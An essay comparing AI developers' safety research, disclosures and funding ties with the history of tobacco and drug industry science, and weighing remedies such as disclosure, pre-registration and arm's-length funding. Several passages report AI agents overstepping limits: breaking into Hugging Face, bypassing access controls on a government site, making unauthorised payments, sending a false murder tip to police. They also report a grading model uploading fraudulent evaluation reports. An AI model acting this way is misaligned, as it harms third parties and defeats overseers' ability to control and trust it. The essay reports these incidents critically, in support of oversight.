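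Privacy was a legitimate concern after Cambridge Analytica, which had obtained its data through an academic's app, but some of the rules distorted research. Companies typically required researchers to delete any post that the platform had removed. Researchers who complied would lose much of the worst content and underestimate how much of it users had seen. The data feeds also contained more about what users posted than about what the platform's algorithm showed them, so researchers could study users' behaviour far more easily than the company's design choices. This could shift blame to users even if no company had asked for it.

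Researchers can instead collect public posts with automated tools, or ask users to donate their data, but companies have fought this too. Facebook sent a letter to the researchers behind New York University's Ad Observatory, which collected political advertisements from volunteers, telling them to stop, and in August 2021 it disabled their accounts. Bak-Coleman and colleagues write that Facebook sued the project, but it did not. X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that had used collected posts to report a rise in hate speech after Musk bought the company. A federal judge dismissed the suit in March 2024.

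Facebook's largest attempt at sharing data followed Zuckerberg's 2018 promise to the Senate. The programme, Social Science One, offered researchers data on the links that people shared. Researchers waited almost two years for the data and had published several papers before it emerged that nearly half of the users it should have covered were missing. Bak-Coleman and colleagues report no sign that Facebook left them out on purpose, but researchers had no other data to check the company's figures against. Even an honest error by the sponsor could therefore spread unnoticed through several independent studies.

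When Meta later worked with academics on the 2020 US election, every experiment needed the company's approval. The independent observer Meta had appointed called the arrangement "independence by permission". The description also fits a newer project on teenagers' well-being, which Meta runs with the Center for Open Science, a non-profit that promotes transparent research. Four selected laboratories will receive data on teenage users, but they may not ask what content the teenagers saw. Meta's own research had found that content resembling eating disorder material made up 10.5% of what teenagers with body image problems saw, compared with 3.3% for other teenagers. The laboratories would have no way to detect that difference.

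AI companies' usage logs raise the same problem, but the data is more sensitive because people tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and crimes. A developer has good reason not to share these conversations with outsiders. It could still run a researcher's analysis on its own computers and release only the totals, but the researcher would have to trust, as the Social Science One teams did, that the company had supplied complete data.

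### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, has had unusually deep access to Anthropic. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on November 5, METR estimated from internal data that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Faster progress could leave less time to find out whether each new model is safe, so the public has an interest in knowing how fast models are improving.

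Readers could not check much of the reasoning, however, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up their AI research too. That is a serious reason, since releasing the details could worsen the problem METR was studying. But a company would also have commercial reasons to hide details that are useful to its competitors, and outsiders can't tell which reason mattered more.

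The FDA also withholds parts of its drug trial files from the public to protect trade secrets. But a drug company must submit its raw data to the agency before it can sell the drug, while METR sees only what Anthropic agrees to show it. If Anthropic had refused, METR could not have written the assessment.

The arrangement did not stop METR from concluding that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration, or from publishing this criticism while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. The criticism is better evidence of METR's independence than any statement about its funding. It doesn't prove that the redacted material would support METR's estimate, but METR's staff had seen that material and would have had reason to object if the redactions made the published account misleading.

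### Evaluators' rules on company money

METR says on its website that it has not taken payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although they have given it free access to models and computing credits. Pymetrics, by contrast, paid the auditors who tested its hiring software, and commercial testing firms such as Irregular sell their services to developers. Like the contractors that run trials for drug companies, these firms have a reason to keep their customers happy.

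Refusing fees doesn't remove every tie. Transformer reports that METR's founder and several of its researchers came from frontier developers, and that it has hired people from Coefficient and other organisations in the same philanthropic circle. Such ties are hard to avoid because few people have the necessary skills, and most of them have worked for the companies at some point.

Access can also give a company influence. In its August 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5, METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had required the right to review and approve the text because OpenAI had shared sensitive information. METR said none of its other published reports had come with that condition. Medical editors would worry if a drug company could approve a trial report before publication, even if it had not paid the researchers.

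An evaluator also has to consider its access to the next model, because a developer can stop inviting evaluators that embarrass it, much as drug companies dropped the heart researcher Winkle. An investigator could look for this by recording which evaluators had early access to each new model, how critical their reports were, and whether the more critical evaluators had less access the next time. Part of that record is already public, because developers name some of their outside testers when they release a model. The record would not show which evaluators softened a report to avoid losing access.

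## What AI companies stand to gain or lose from safety findings

A developer's temptation to pressure an evaluator depends on how much it would lose from a bad result. Cigarette makers stood to lose almost everything. Smoke from every brand could cause cancer, nobody knew how to make a cigarette that didn't, and in the 1950s the companies sold little else, so honest research on one brand threatened them all. In the early 1980s, two Philip Morris scientists, Victor DeNoble and Paul Mele, found that rats would keep pressing a lever to get nicotine, a standard sign that a drug is addictive. The company made them withdraw a paper that a journal had accepted, and in 1984 it closed their laboratory.

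An unfavorable trial usually ruins only one of a large drug company's products. Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx in 2004 after a trial found that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. The year before, Vioxx had brought in about $2.5 billion of Merck's $22.5 billion in sales. Merck survived, although it later paid $4.85 billion to settle patients' lawsuits. So a drug company has reason both to play down a danger and to find it early.

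OpenAI and Anthropic sell little besides AI, much as cigarette makers sold little besides cigarettes, so a danger common to all advanced models would threaten nearly all their revenue. Google could fall back on advertising. But many safety findings threaten little revenue, and some may increase it. The effect depends on whether the developer can fix the problem and on what the problem implies about its model's abilities.

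| Finding | Example | Effect on the developer | Bias to expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flaw it can fix | An agent deletes customers' files | Lost sales until the repair, then a better product | Plenty of research, published late and alongside a repair |
| A danger it can't fix | No known training method stops very capable models from deceiving their supervisors | Pressure to stop building | Little research, low estimates of risk, calls for more evidence |
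| An impressive danger | A model can break into well-defended networks | Publicity for its power, and a case for rules that burden rivals | Overstated danger, announced early and prominently |

When a flaw can be fixed, the developer needs accurate results for its own use, because businesses won't pay for agents that leak their data or fake the results of software tests. The developer should therefore be fairly honest in its internal research, for much the same reason that Krauth and colleagues suggested for drug companies' cautious animal studies. Bias is more likely in what the company publishes, especially if it uses an easy test to show that the repair worked. The commercial motive also applies to only some safety research. A tendency to deceive that would appear only in much stronger models costs the company nothing today, so a company short of money might cut research on it first.

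If research finds a danger that can't be fixed, the cost to a developer depends on what its competitors do. Suppose the developer expects to earn $100 billion if everyone carries on, $20 billion if it alone stops, and $90 billion if all developers slow down together. A finding that obliged it to stop alone would cost it $80 billion, eight times the $10 billion cost of a finding that led to a common rule to slow down. The pressure to understate danger should be strongest in a company that has promised to stop unilaterally. Such a company also has a reason to withdraw its promise.

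Companies usually have reason to play down the dangers of their products, but an AI company may have reason to exaggerate a danger that shows how capable its model is. Evidence that smoking caused cancer did not help sell cigarettes, whereas evidence that a model is good enough at hacking to be dangerous might attract business customers. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text for its time, because people might misuse it. Some researchers accused the company of seeking publicity. OpenAI released the full model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Either caution or a desire for publicity could explain the decision to withhold the model, so it is weak evidence of OpenAI's motive.

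### Liggett's safer cigarette

In the 1970s, scientists at Liggett, the manufacturer that stayed out of the tobacco industry's joint research committee in 1953, developed a cigarette containing palladium, a metal that helped break down harmful compounds in the smoke. Tar from these cigarettes caused far fewer tumours on the skin of mice. Liggett did not take this opportunity to make its product safer, even though a company that can do so seems to have a good reason to pay for the research.

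Liggett never sold the cigarette it had developed to be safer. James Mold, who had helped to run the company's research, testified in a lawsuit that came to trial in 1988. He said that the company's lawyers took control of the project, and that the company feared selling a safer cigarette would amount to admitting that its others were dangerous. He also testified that Liggett's president had told him that Philip Morris threatened to "clobber" the company if it went ahead. Liggett disputed that it had suppressed the cigarette, and tests on mice could not prove that it would be safer for people. Judge Kessler later found too little evidence that the industry as a whole had deliberately kept less hazardous cigarettes off the market.

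If Mold was right, Liggett had a reason not to sell a safer cigarette, because doing so would have increased its liability for the cigarettes it was already selling. AI developers have less of this problem. They replace their models every few months and advertise each as an improvement, so releasing a safer model is not a damaging admission about the last one. Lawsuits could change that, because a lawyer defending a chatbot company may see research into a flaw as evidence for the people suing over it. Four Meta employees have accused the company's lawyers of discouraging research for a similar reason.

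Liggett also broke with the other tobacco companies later, when its interests changed. By 1997 it had only about 2% of the US market and could not afford to lose a large case. That March it settled with 22 states, admitted that smoking causes cancer and that nicotine is addictive, and agreed to hand over internal documents. The science was at least as damaging to cigarette sales as before, but Liggett had fewer sales to protect and more to gain from a settlement.

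### Philip Morris's support for regulation

In 2009 Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration power to regulate cigarettes. Philip Morris, which sold about half the cigarettes in the United States, supported the law, while its largest rivals, Reynolds and Lorillard, opposed it. Opponents called it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act", after Philip Morris's main brand. The law restricted advertising, which a famous brand needs less than its competitors do, and required companies to get permission before selling new products. It also barred the agency from banning cigarettes or requiring companies to remove all nicotine.

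Philip Morris publicly accepted the scientific consensus on smoking and cancer in 1999, ten years before the Tobacco Control Act gave the FDA authority over tobacco. By 2009 the admission did the company little harm, and it supported the law, which offered it a more predictable market. Major health groups also supported the law because it could protect smokers by letting the FDA limit harmful ingredients and by stopping companies from calling cigarettes "light".

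AI developers face the same suspicion. In *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs*, Ellen (2024) suggests that AI companies may lobby for rules whose paperwork would drive out smaller competitors, or for rules about a hypothetical future that restrict nobody now. In October 2025, David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to pursue regulatory capture, in which a company shapes rules to its own advantage.

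The month before, Anthropic had endorsed SB 53, a California law that requires large developers to publish safety frameworks. Its heavier duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which spares the start-ups that a dominant company would most want to burden. However, Anthropic said it already followed much of what the law required, so compliance would cost it less than it would cost a large rival starting from scratch. This advantage is weaker than the one Philip Morris got, but companies' support for rules would be better evidence of sincerity if the rules forced them to change what they do.

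### What the companies publish about their own models

Compared with tobacco companies, frontier developers publish a surprising amount of evidence against themselves. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI set up a page listing incidents in which its models had done things they should not have. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, counted 19 by October 16. In one, a model that OpenAI called "highly persistent" bypassed the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. Its written reasoning repeatedly raised the question of whether this was ethical. In another, a model made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet it was not authorised to use. In the most recent, from October 6, a model that OpenAI uses to grade other models tried to upload fraudulent reports about an evaluation.

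Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes models that exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted forms on real websites and worked around restrictions on data. Anthropic judged the real-world impact "minimal". *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (Stan, 2026) reports that one model sent a false tip about a murder to a police department, and others filed 20 incomplete visa applications with the State Department. After Anthropic briefed the White House, officials said that AI companies must notify the people affected by such incidents.

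The tobacco council's grants led to thousands of papers by outside scientists, but the cigarette makers did not publish a running list of the harm from their own brands. Still, most of these AI disclosures concern flaws that the companies present as fixable, and publishing those is compatible with self-interest. OpenAI's account of the hospital data listed repairs, including blocking live internet access during training and tests. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that both companies put much of the blame on small operational mistakes and on tasks so hard that they drove the agents to cheat. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Anthropic traced three break-ins to a network that a contractor had set up incorrectly.

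A company can correct a network setting in an afternoon, but it can't easily explain why an agent with an open connection breaks into other people's computers, or guarantee that the next model won't. Forlini notes that there is no known sure way to prevent this behaviour. The incident therefore looks like a fixable flaw if readers focus on the network, but closer to a danger without a fix if they focus on the agent.

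A company's decision to publish also depends on the risk of exposure. If announcing an incident would cost $10 million in lost business and exposure after a cover-up would cost $40 million, hiding it saves money on average only when the chance of exposure is below 25%. Hugging Face could see the damage to its own systems, and a police department keeps the tips it receives, so even a selfish company might have disclosed those incidents. A disclosure is better evidence of candour when outsiders were unlikely to find out otherwise.

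According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's August 2026 risk report disclosed that the filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone make a biological weapon did not run on contractors' conversations for eleven months, until April 2026. The report also raised Anthropic's estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz observes that the company did not have to reveal much of this. He took it as a moderately good sign, provided that Anthropic had not left out the worst, which readers cannot check.

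### Late discoveries and late disclosures

Most of OpenAI's 19 incidents happened in May or June 2026, and the company did not discover or disclose them until months later. The delay does not necessarily mean that OpenAI concealed them, because it learned of some of them late. Three of the four cases it added in October had happened in June, but OpenAI did not know about them until August or September. One of its security engineers told a conference that the company learned its agents had broken out of their test environment a second time only when Hugging Face announced the attack.

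Anthropic missed an incident too. In July it searched about 141,000 transcripts and reported three break-ins, then found a fourth in August while gathering transcripts for METR. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the much larger search that followed. A first scan of 481 million transcripts flagged 9.2 million, or about 2%, for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed those. The search found no other incidents as severe. It was a serious effort, though Anthropic chose the method and its own model did most of the reading.

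OpenAI's silence about a German wiki is harder to explain as ignorance. From mid-May its agents made more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a German-language forum for programmers, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. Reuters reported that OpenAI had known for weeks and kept quiet while it dealt with the Hugging Face breach. The company confirmed the incident in September, after outside researchers had published the evidence. It said it had considered the edits similar to misbehaviour it had already described, and that the industry had no clear standard for reporting such incidents. The second point has some merit, since the European Union's code of practice, which OpenAI signed, sets deadlines for reporting incidents but not for this kind (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*).

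OpenAI's defence is weakest on what it told the organisations investigating Hugging Face. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident* that OpenAI left the wiki out of what METR and Redwood could examine, although the wiki helped to explain how the agents had learned to communicate. The edits were on a public website, so exposure was always likely, and OpenAI either misjudged that risk or sincerely thought the incident unimportant. Mowshowitz concludes that developers should no longer decide for themselves whether to disclose such events. OpenAI published its first reports under a new disclosure framework within two weeks of confirming the incident (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*).

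### Estimates of a danger that argues for slowing down

A developer can easily be candid about network settings. Its reports on dangers whose obvious remedy is slower development are a better test of the tobacco comparison. For example, AI could greatly speed up the building of its successors, and a developer that admits this invites demands to give up its lead.

METR has twice found Anthropic's published risk reports too reassuring about automated R&D. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) objected that the February report overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate research before fully automating it. METR also doubted how much staff surveys can establish, because its own research had shown that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get.

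In its public August report, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read. The private report gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote that it seemed "plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators.

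The public sentence may have been literally true, since 1.97 is less than 2, but most readers would have taken it to mean that the company was some way short of doubling its speed. Some drug trials similarly had conclusions that were more favourable than their results. The gap matters here because Anthropic's policy requires extra precautions when progress is fast enough. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company had already crossed its early warning threshold, but agrees that the risk of catastrophe from its models in July was low. Readers can't fully check that judgement, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relied on.

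On November 10, five days after METR published, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected of future models. A company about to sell shares has a strong legal reason to disclose risks, since investors can sue over any it leaves out. It may therefore sound more worried in a prospectus than in a report to the public.

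Both of METR's criticisms concern underestimates, as one would expect from the payoffs. But two reports from one company are a small sample, and outsiders know about the gap in August only because Anthropic let METR read the private version. Developers that share less may have larger gaps that outsiders cannot see.

### The employees' letter and the statement against Anthropic

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" the automation of AI research. Tobacco company employees never made a public appeal on this scale. The Philip Morris researchers DeNoble and Mele could not speak publicly about their nicotine research until 1994, when the company released them from their confidentiality agreements.

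The signers spoke for themselves, not their employers, but many of them presumably own shares that a slowdown could make less valuable. They also asked for a rule that applies to everyone, which is the option the payoffs favour. The letter is good evidence that a large group of employees is sincerely concerned about the danger, but weaker evidence of how a company would behave if it had to stop alone.

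In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. On November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling it "not a safe AI company". The Center cited the February decision and accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. By the organisers' count, more than 1,000 people signed within a week, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker.

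A company protecting its revenue would withdraw a promise to stop unilaterally, but so might a sincere company that believed less careful rivals would carry on regardless. Neither the decision nor the signatures show which motive was at work. The signers include both safety researchers and accelerationists, who want AI to develop faster, and these groups can agree that Anthropic is inconsistent while disagreeing about the danger. The Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, has advised xAI, one of Anthropic's competitors.

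### Arguments about what the companies intend

Cognitive scientist Olivia Guest believes that AI companies are lying to sell their products. In *We've been here before!* (Guest, 2026), she writes that there is no reason to think the industry differs from tobacco, and much to suggest that it is "knowingly" misleading the public. She notes that cigarette companies still publish medical research, partly through drug and inhaler businesses they have bought, and that technology companies also fund academics, whose conflicts of interest often go unmentioned.

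Her examples establish a motive and a method but not knowledge, the part of the accusation that made tobacco exceptional. For technology companies she cites Abdalla and Abdalla, who expressly decline to claim that the companies are influencing academia on purpose. The evidence she quotes about Philip Morris's campaign against research on environmental toxins comes from internal documents released through lawsuits, and she has no such documents for AI. Her case is stronger as an argument for caution, because the public has reason to distrust an industry that has the means and the motive to mislead, even before anyone can prove intent.

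Ellen makes a different accusation, that safety research launders the companies' reputations. Looking serious about safety helps a developer recruit idealistic engineers, lobby politicians and attract customers. This can be true even if every safety researcher is sincere and every paper is sound, just as the tobacco council's honest biology research could also serve as publicity. Ellen also argues that methods for inspecting and aligning models help companies sell those models. One reply is that if a careful researcher turned down the job, a less careful person would take it, and the company would get nearly the same publicity. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that lists jobs at these companies, also disagreed with Ellen, and thinks working there can be the best step for some people.

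The defenders' best argument is that a safer AI model is worth more, which was never true of any cigarette Liggett was willing to sell. Ellen's point about commercial usefulness partly supports them, because it implies that companies would fund some safety work even if nobody were watching. A company that cared only about its reputation would favour safety projects that are easy to publicise and drop them when public interest faded. One that cared only about sales would pay for work on its current products and neglect longer-term dangers. Both would avoid research on whether to stop AI development, so the few researchers asking that question would need other funders.

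### What the lawsuits against OpenAI could reveal

Historians can describe the cigarette makers' intentions because they can compare what the companies said privately with what they said publicly. In 1963 Addison Yeaman, Brown & Williamson's general counsel, wrote in a memorandum that "nicotine is addictive". In 1994 the company's chief executive told Congress under oath that he believed it was not. Nothing comparable has emerged about a frontier developer's safety research. The closest case is METR's reading of Anthropic's two August reports, where the private version was more uncertain than the public one but did not contradict it outright.

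Smokers sued cigarette companies from 1954 onward, but for four decades the companies outspent them and few internal documents became public. States had more money and patience. Minnesota sued in August 1994, obtained tens of millions of pages, and settled in May 1998 on terms that opened the documents to the public. Those terms mattered as much as the lawsuit, because American courts often let companies keep the documents they hand over confidential, and a settlement can keep them confidential after the case ends.

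Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, following Florida's suit in June, Tech Policy Press reported. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. On November 16 California sued over the Hugging Face attack, which the state calls a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times. To prove such claims, the states will want to know what OpenAI's staff knew and when, so they are likely to ask for internal test results, safety reviews and messages about what to tell the public. These would be close equivalents of the cigarette makers' papers on cancer. If California's case moved at the pace of Minnesota's tobacco case, it would settle in about August 2030.

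Several things could keep the companies' internal documents from becoming public. OpenAI could settle early without agreeing to publish anything. It could also win its case, or persuade a judge that details of its safeguards would help hackers, an excuse no cigarette company had. The Federal Trade Commission has subpoenaed both OpenAI and Anthropic, but it generally keeps what it collects confidential unless it brings a case.

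Even a full release of documents might reveal little about grants to outside researchers. Minnesota and the Justice Department accused the tobacco council of taking part in the fraud, so its files were central to their cases. The states' suits against OpenAI concern its products and security. Documents from those suits could show whether the company hid a danger it knew about, but they would show why it funded a particular professor only if someone had happened to record the reason in the same files.

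## Which remedies from medicine and tobacco control carry over to AI

Journals, universities and governments can limit a sponsor's influence without knowing its motives, which is useful for AI because the companies' internal files may stay closed for years. The four main remedies from medicine and tobacco control, ordered from weakest to strongest, are disclosing ties, registering studies in advance, passing the money through an independent body, and sequestration (refusing the money or sharply cutting the ties).

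### Disclosing the ties

Disclosure lets the funding continue and relies on readers to take it into account. Leading medical journals tightened their disclosure rules in the early 2000s, as did *Science* and *Nature*. These rules depend on authors to report their own ties, and authors in social media research declared fewer than half of theirs. The US Physician Payments Sunshine Act of 2010 instead requires makers of drugs and medical devices to report nearly all their payments to doctors, including meals and travel. The government has published these reports online since 2014.

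Experiments have given different results on how much readers use such information. In a 2012 study in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues showed 269 American doctors summaries of trials of invented drugs, varying the quality of the trial and the funder. The odds that a doctor would prescribe the drug were about half as high when the summary named a drug company as when it named the National Institutes of Health. This held for careful trials as well as careless ones. In a 2019 experiment at the *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, Leslie John and colleagues sent the authors' declarations of interest to some peer reviewers but not others, and the two groups gave the papers almost identical ratings.

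The right discount for company funding is usually modest. Suppose a reader thinks a drug has an even chance of working. If an independent trial would be favourable 80% of the time when the drug works and 20% of the time when it doesn't, a favourable result should raise her confidence to 80%. Suppose a company trial would be favourable 90% of the time when the drug works and 37% of the time when it doesn't. Company trials would then be 1.27 times as likely to be favourable overall, which is Cochrane's figure, and a favourable result should raise her confidence to 71%. She would be nine points too confident if she treated the company trial as independent, and 21 points too doubtful if she ignored it.

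Patients made little use of the Sunshine Act's data at first. In a survey by Genevieve Pham-Kanter and colleagues from around the time the database opened, about 5% of respondents knew whether their own doctor had taken industry money. The data are more useful to researchers and journalists, who can look at a whole profession. Detecting industrial selection or distraction research requires that wider view, because disclosure on a single honest paper can't reveal either one. Readers would need to know who funded the other papers and which studies nobody funded.

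AI developers could easily file similar reports, listing grants, consulting fees, free computing and early access to models. Outsiders could then check whether researchers disclose this support, as Bak-Coleman and colleagues did with Meta's voluntary list of people it has funded. The list has more than a thousand names, but they found only 472 publications by independent academics that acknowledged Facebook or Meta as a funder. Some people on the list may have published nothing with the money, but most academics write more than one paper, so the gap suggests that many did not acknowledge Meta's funding.

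A disclosure also has to be specific. The appeal for more evidence on AI policy had 17 authors, five of whom had unlisted company affiliations. According to Casper and colleagues, a note added later stated that "several authors" had unlisted affiliations but didn't name the authors or the companies.

Naming the immediate funder may not be enough either. *New Philosophy of AI Initiatives* (Weinberg, 2026) reported that the London School of Economics had received $5.3 million from Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, for a research group that will focus mainly on the challenges of transformative AI. Few readers who saw Good Ventures thanked in a paper would know that Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. A useful declaration would include any financial interest that the funder, or the donor behind it, has in a company the research concerns.

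### The philosophers' open letter

Most philosophy journals don't require authors to disclose conflicts of interest, although AI companies now hire and fund philosophers. In July 2026 the philosophers of science Cailin O'Connor and Craig Callender published an open letter asking the journals to require it. O'Connor, who helped develop the models of propaganda and distraction research, has seen "much, much more connection" between industry and philosophy in the past five years (UC Irvine, *Philosophers call for their journals to require conflict of interest disclosures*, 2026). About 170 people had signed the letter by the time she and Callender explained their reasons in *Time for Philosophy's COI Policies to Grow Up* (2026).

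Leiter Reports' *An open letter calling for disclosures of conflicts of interest* (2026) reprints the main proposal. Authors would declare jobs, consulting, grants and investments that could reasonably appear to relate to their research, as well as non-financial ties, including unpaid consulting, "in-kind access to data or models" and close personal relationships with a company's employees. Requiring authors to disclose access suits AI well because evaluators such as METR depend on such access.

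*Philosophy's Alignment Problem* (Kumar, 2026), the best-developed reply to the letter, explains why disclosure matters even in philosophy, where a reader can check the argument on the page. A funded philosopher may pick convenient questions, answer weak objections at length and strong ones briefly, or draw a bolder conclusion than the argument supports. A company could also practice industrial selection by funding philosophers who sincerely believe that a world without work can be meaningful. Kumar therefore accepts the letter's core proposal.

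He thinks the letter overreaches in its details, and that its question about personal relationships is too broad. Requiring declarations for papers already in print would apply a rule that didn't exist when the authors submitted them. He also thinks journals should usually correct a paper with a missing declaration rather than retract it.

Kumar's larger objection is that company money is a minor source of bias in this field. He writes that the vast majority of work in AI ethics is negative about AI, partly because journals and grant committees reward philosophers for finding problems. Academics also have personal reasons to dislike chatbots, which threaten their status and have forced them to redesign their courses. On this view, a few enthusiasts with company grants would make the field more balanced. He adds that the Mellon Foundation, which dominates humanities funding and has prioritized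 social justice in all its grants since 2020, steers research more than Google does.

Callender answered in the comments on the post that a biased minority can still do great harm. Most of the money for research linking smoking to lung cancer came from public and non-profit sources, yet the industry's scientists delayed action for decades. In the propaganda model by Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, a few studies can be enough to mislead policy makers, which supports his point. Kumar replied that professional and social incentives matter more than company money and push philosophers the other way.

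Neither of them has counted the papers, so the overall direction of bias in AI ethics remains unknown. But Kumar identifies a real limit of disclosure. If nearly all academics share a bias against AI, declaring it would put the same sentence on nearly every paper. Readers also discount a paper for its funding only if they distrust the funder. Kumar compares telling colleagues about progressive funding to telling a choir that the church pays you. AI safety has a similar problem, because a reviewer whose salary comes from Coefficient Giving is unlikely to mark down a paper for having the same funder. An editor could do more about this by choosing reviewers who don't share the funder than by asking for another declaration.

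Kumar also fears that disclosure will lead to bans, because the letter ends by suggesting that journals may wish to go further. Callender wrote that he and O'Connor want "transparency, not disassociation", although he personally supports cutting ties with tobacco companies in public health. He pointed to measures between disclosure and a ban, such as the University of California's special review of any tobacco money its researchers want to accept. Kumar asked why anyone would stop at disclosure if AI companies were as harmful as tobacco companies. That is a fair question for people who believe they are that harmful, but it gives no one else a reason to oppose disclosure.

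Patrick Lin, a philosopher who signed the letter, doubted that professors could easily reconstruct who sponsored every conference trip over 20 years. He also asked whether the rules should cover reviewers and editors, who decide what gets published. They should, since a third of the academic editors in the social media study had a disclosable tie. Some publishers already have such a rule. In *Publishing ethics*, Cambridge University Press tells journal editors to declare competing interests and step aside when appropriate. Other disciplines are also revising their policies. Shi, an editor at the online magazine ProMarket, interviewed two scholars who had helped update the 2018 disclosure policy of the largest international society for competition law.

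### Registering tests in advance

Registration restricts what researchers can do, so it depends less on readers. Before they have results, researchers state publicly what they will measure and which outcome will count. The US government opened its public register, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, compared large heart trials of drugs and dietary supplements published before and after the register opened, all funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 on, two (8%) did.

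Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other heart-related measure. If researchers had been free to choose their main outcome afterwards, nearly half of the later trials could have reported a success, close to the earlier rate. Seven of the 30 earlier papers hadn't specified a main outcome.

Something else that changed around 2000 could also have caused the drop, because all of the later trials were registered before publication and none of the earlier ones were. Kaplan and Irvin found no sign that researchers had switched to tougher comparisons, since about 60% of the trials used a placebo in both periods. Researchers did move away from surrogate endpoints, the kind of measure that misled doctors about the heart rhythm drugs. Ten of the 17 early successes were on these measures, such as blood pressure, weight or the state of the arteries. But in the paper's list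 of trials, the success rate fell by a similar amount among those that counted events such as deaths, heart attacks and strokes, from seven in 14 trials to one in 21.

Timing is a bigger problem for the explanation, because 18 of the 25 later trials began before the register opened, some as early as 1991. Registration could have stopped their researchers from switching outcomes at the end, but it couldn't have changed the original designs. Heart patients were also receiving better standard care by then, which left less for a new drug to improve. Registration probably explains part of the drop, but we can't tell how much from these data.

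All 55 trials received public money, so the study is mainly evidence about the temptation for researchers, rather than companies, to pick a favourable outcome. Still, companies had contributed money or drugs to 23 of the 25 later trials, and only two of those 23 found a benefit.

A register of AI model tests would need to identify the exact version of the model, the test, and who paid for the test. It would also need to record how many times the testers made each request, whether the model's safeguards were on, and what score the developer would treat as dangerous. A deadline for results would make abandoned tests visible, as the missing antidepressant trials in Oostrom's study were.

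Developers publish much less than this now. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of openness. The average was about 41, down from 58 in 2024, although the two aren't strictly comparable because the 2025 edition revised many of the indicators and added new companies. Companies tended to publish many test results for their main models but often gave too little detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. None adequately disclosed how much the test questions overlapped with the model's training data.

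A developer could get around a register by running its tests before registering them. A drug company can hardly do this, but a developer could try 20 versions of a safety test in an afternoon, register the three on which its model did best, and then rerun those three as registered. Every entry would be true, and the developer would appear to have followed the rules.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe the same weakness in registered reports, in which a journal reviews a study's plan and promises to publish the results whatever they are. A social media company could analyse its own data in private and approach academics only if it liked the results. The journal's promise would then guarantee the company a peer-reviewed paper. Researchers also depart from registered plans, sometimes for good reasons. One study in Meta's project on the 2020 US election disclosed about three dozen departures.

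Outsiders could prevent much of this by writing the test questions after the developer has finalized the model. An auditor could also check the register against the developer's computer logs, which should show any earlier test runs, if the developer granted access. Bak-Coleman and colleagues suggest a milder rule for social media companies, which would have to disclose what experiments they had run but could keep the results private.

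Medical journals enforced registration by refusing to publish unregistered trials, a rule the leading ones adopted in 2005. AI developers publish their system cards on their own websites, where no editor can reject them. A regulator would have to require developers to register their tests, or large customers would have to refuse models whose tests weren't registered.

### Money at arm's length

Disclosure and registration don't prevent a company from choosing which researchers to fund. An arm's-length body can, because the company pays but other people decide how to spend the money. However, some of these bodies are much more independent than others.

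The US Environmental Protection Agency and the car industry set up the Health Effects Institute in 1980 to study air pollution, and each has traditionally paid about half of the institute's core budget. One committee of scientists chooses the research, and a separate committee reviews the results. The institute publishes both favourable and unfavourable findings, and it takes no position on regulation.

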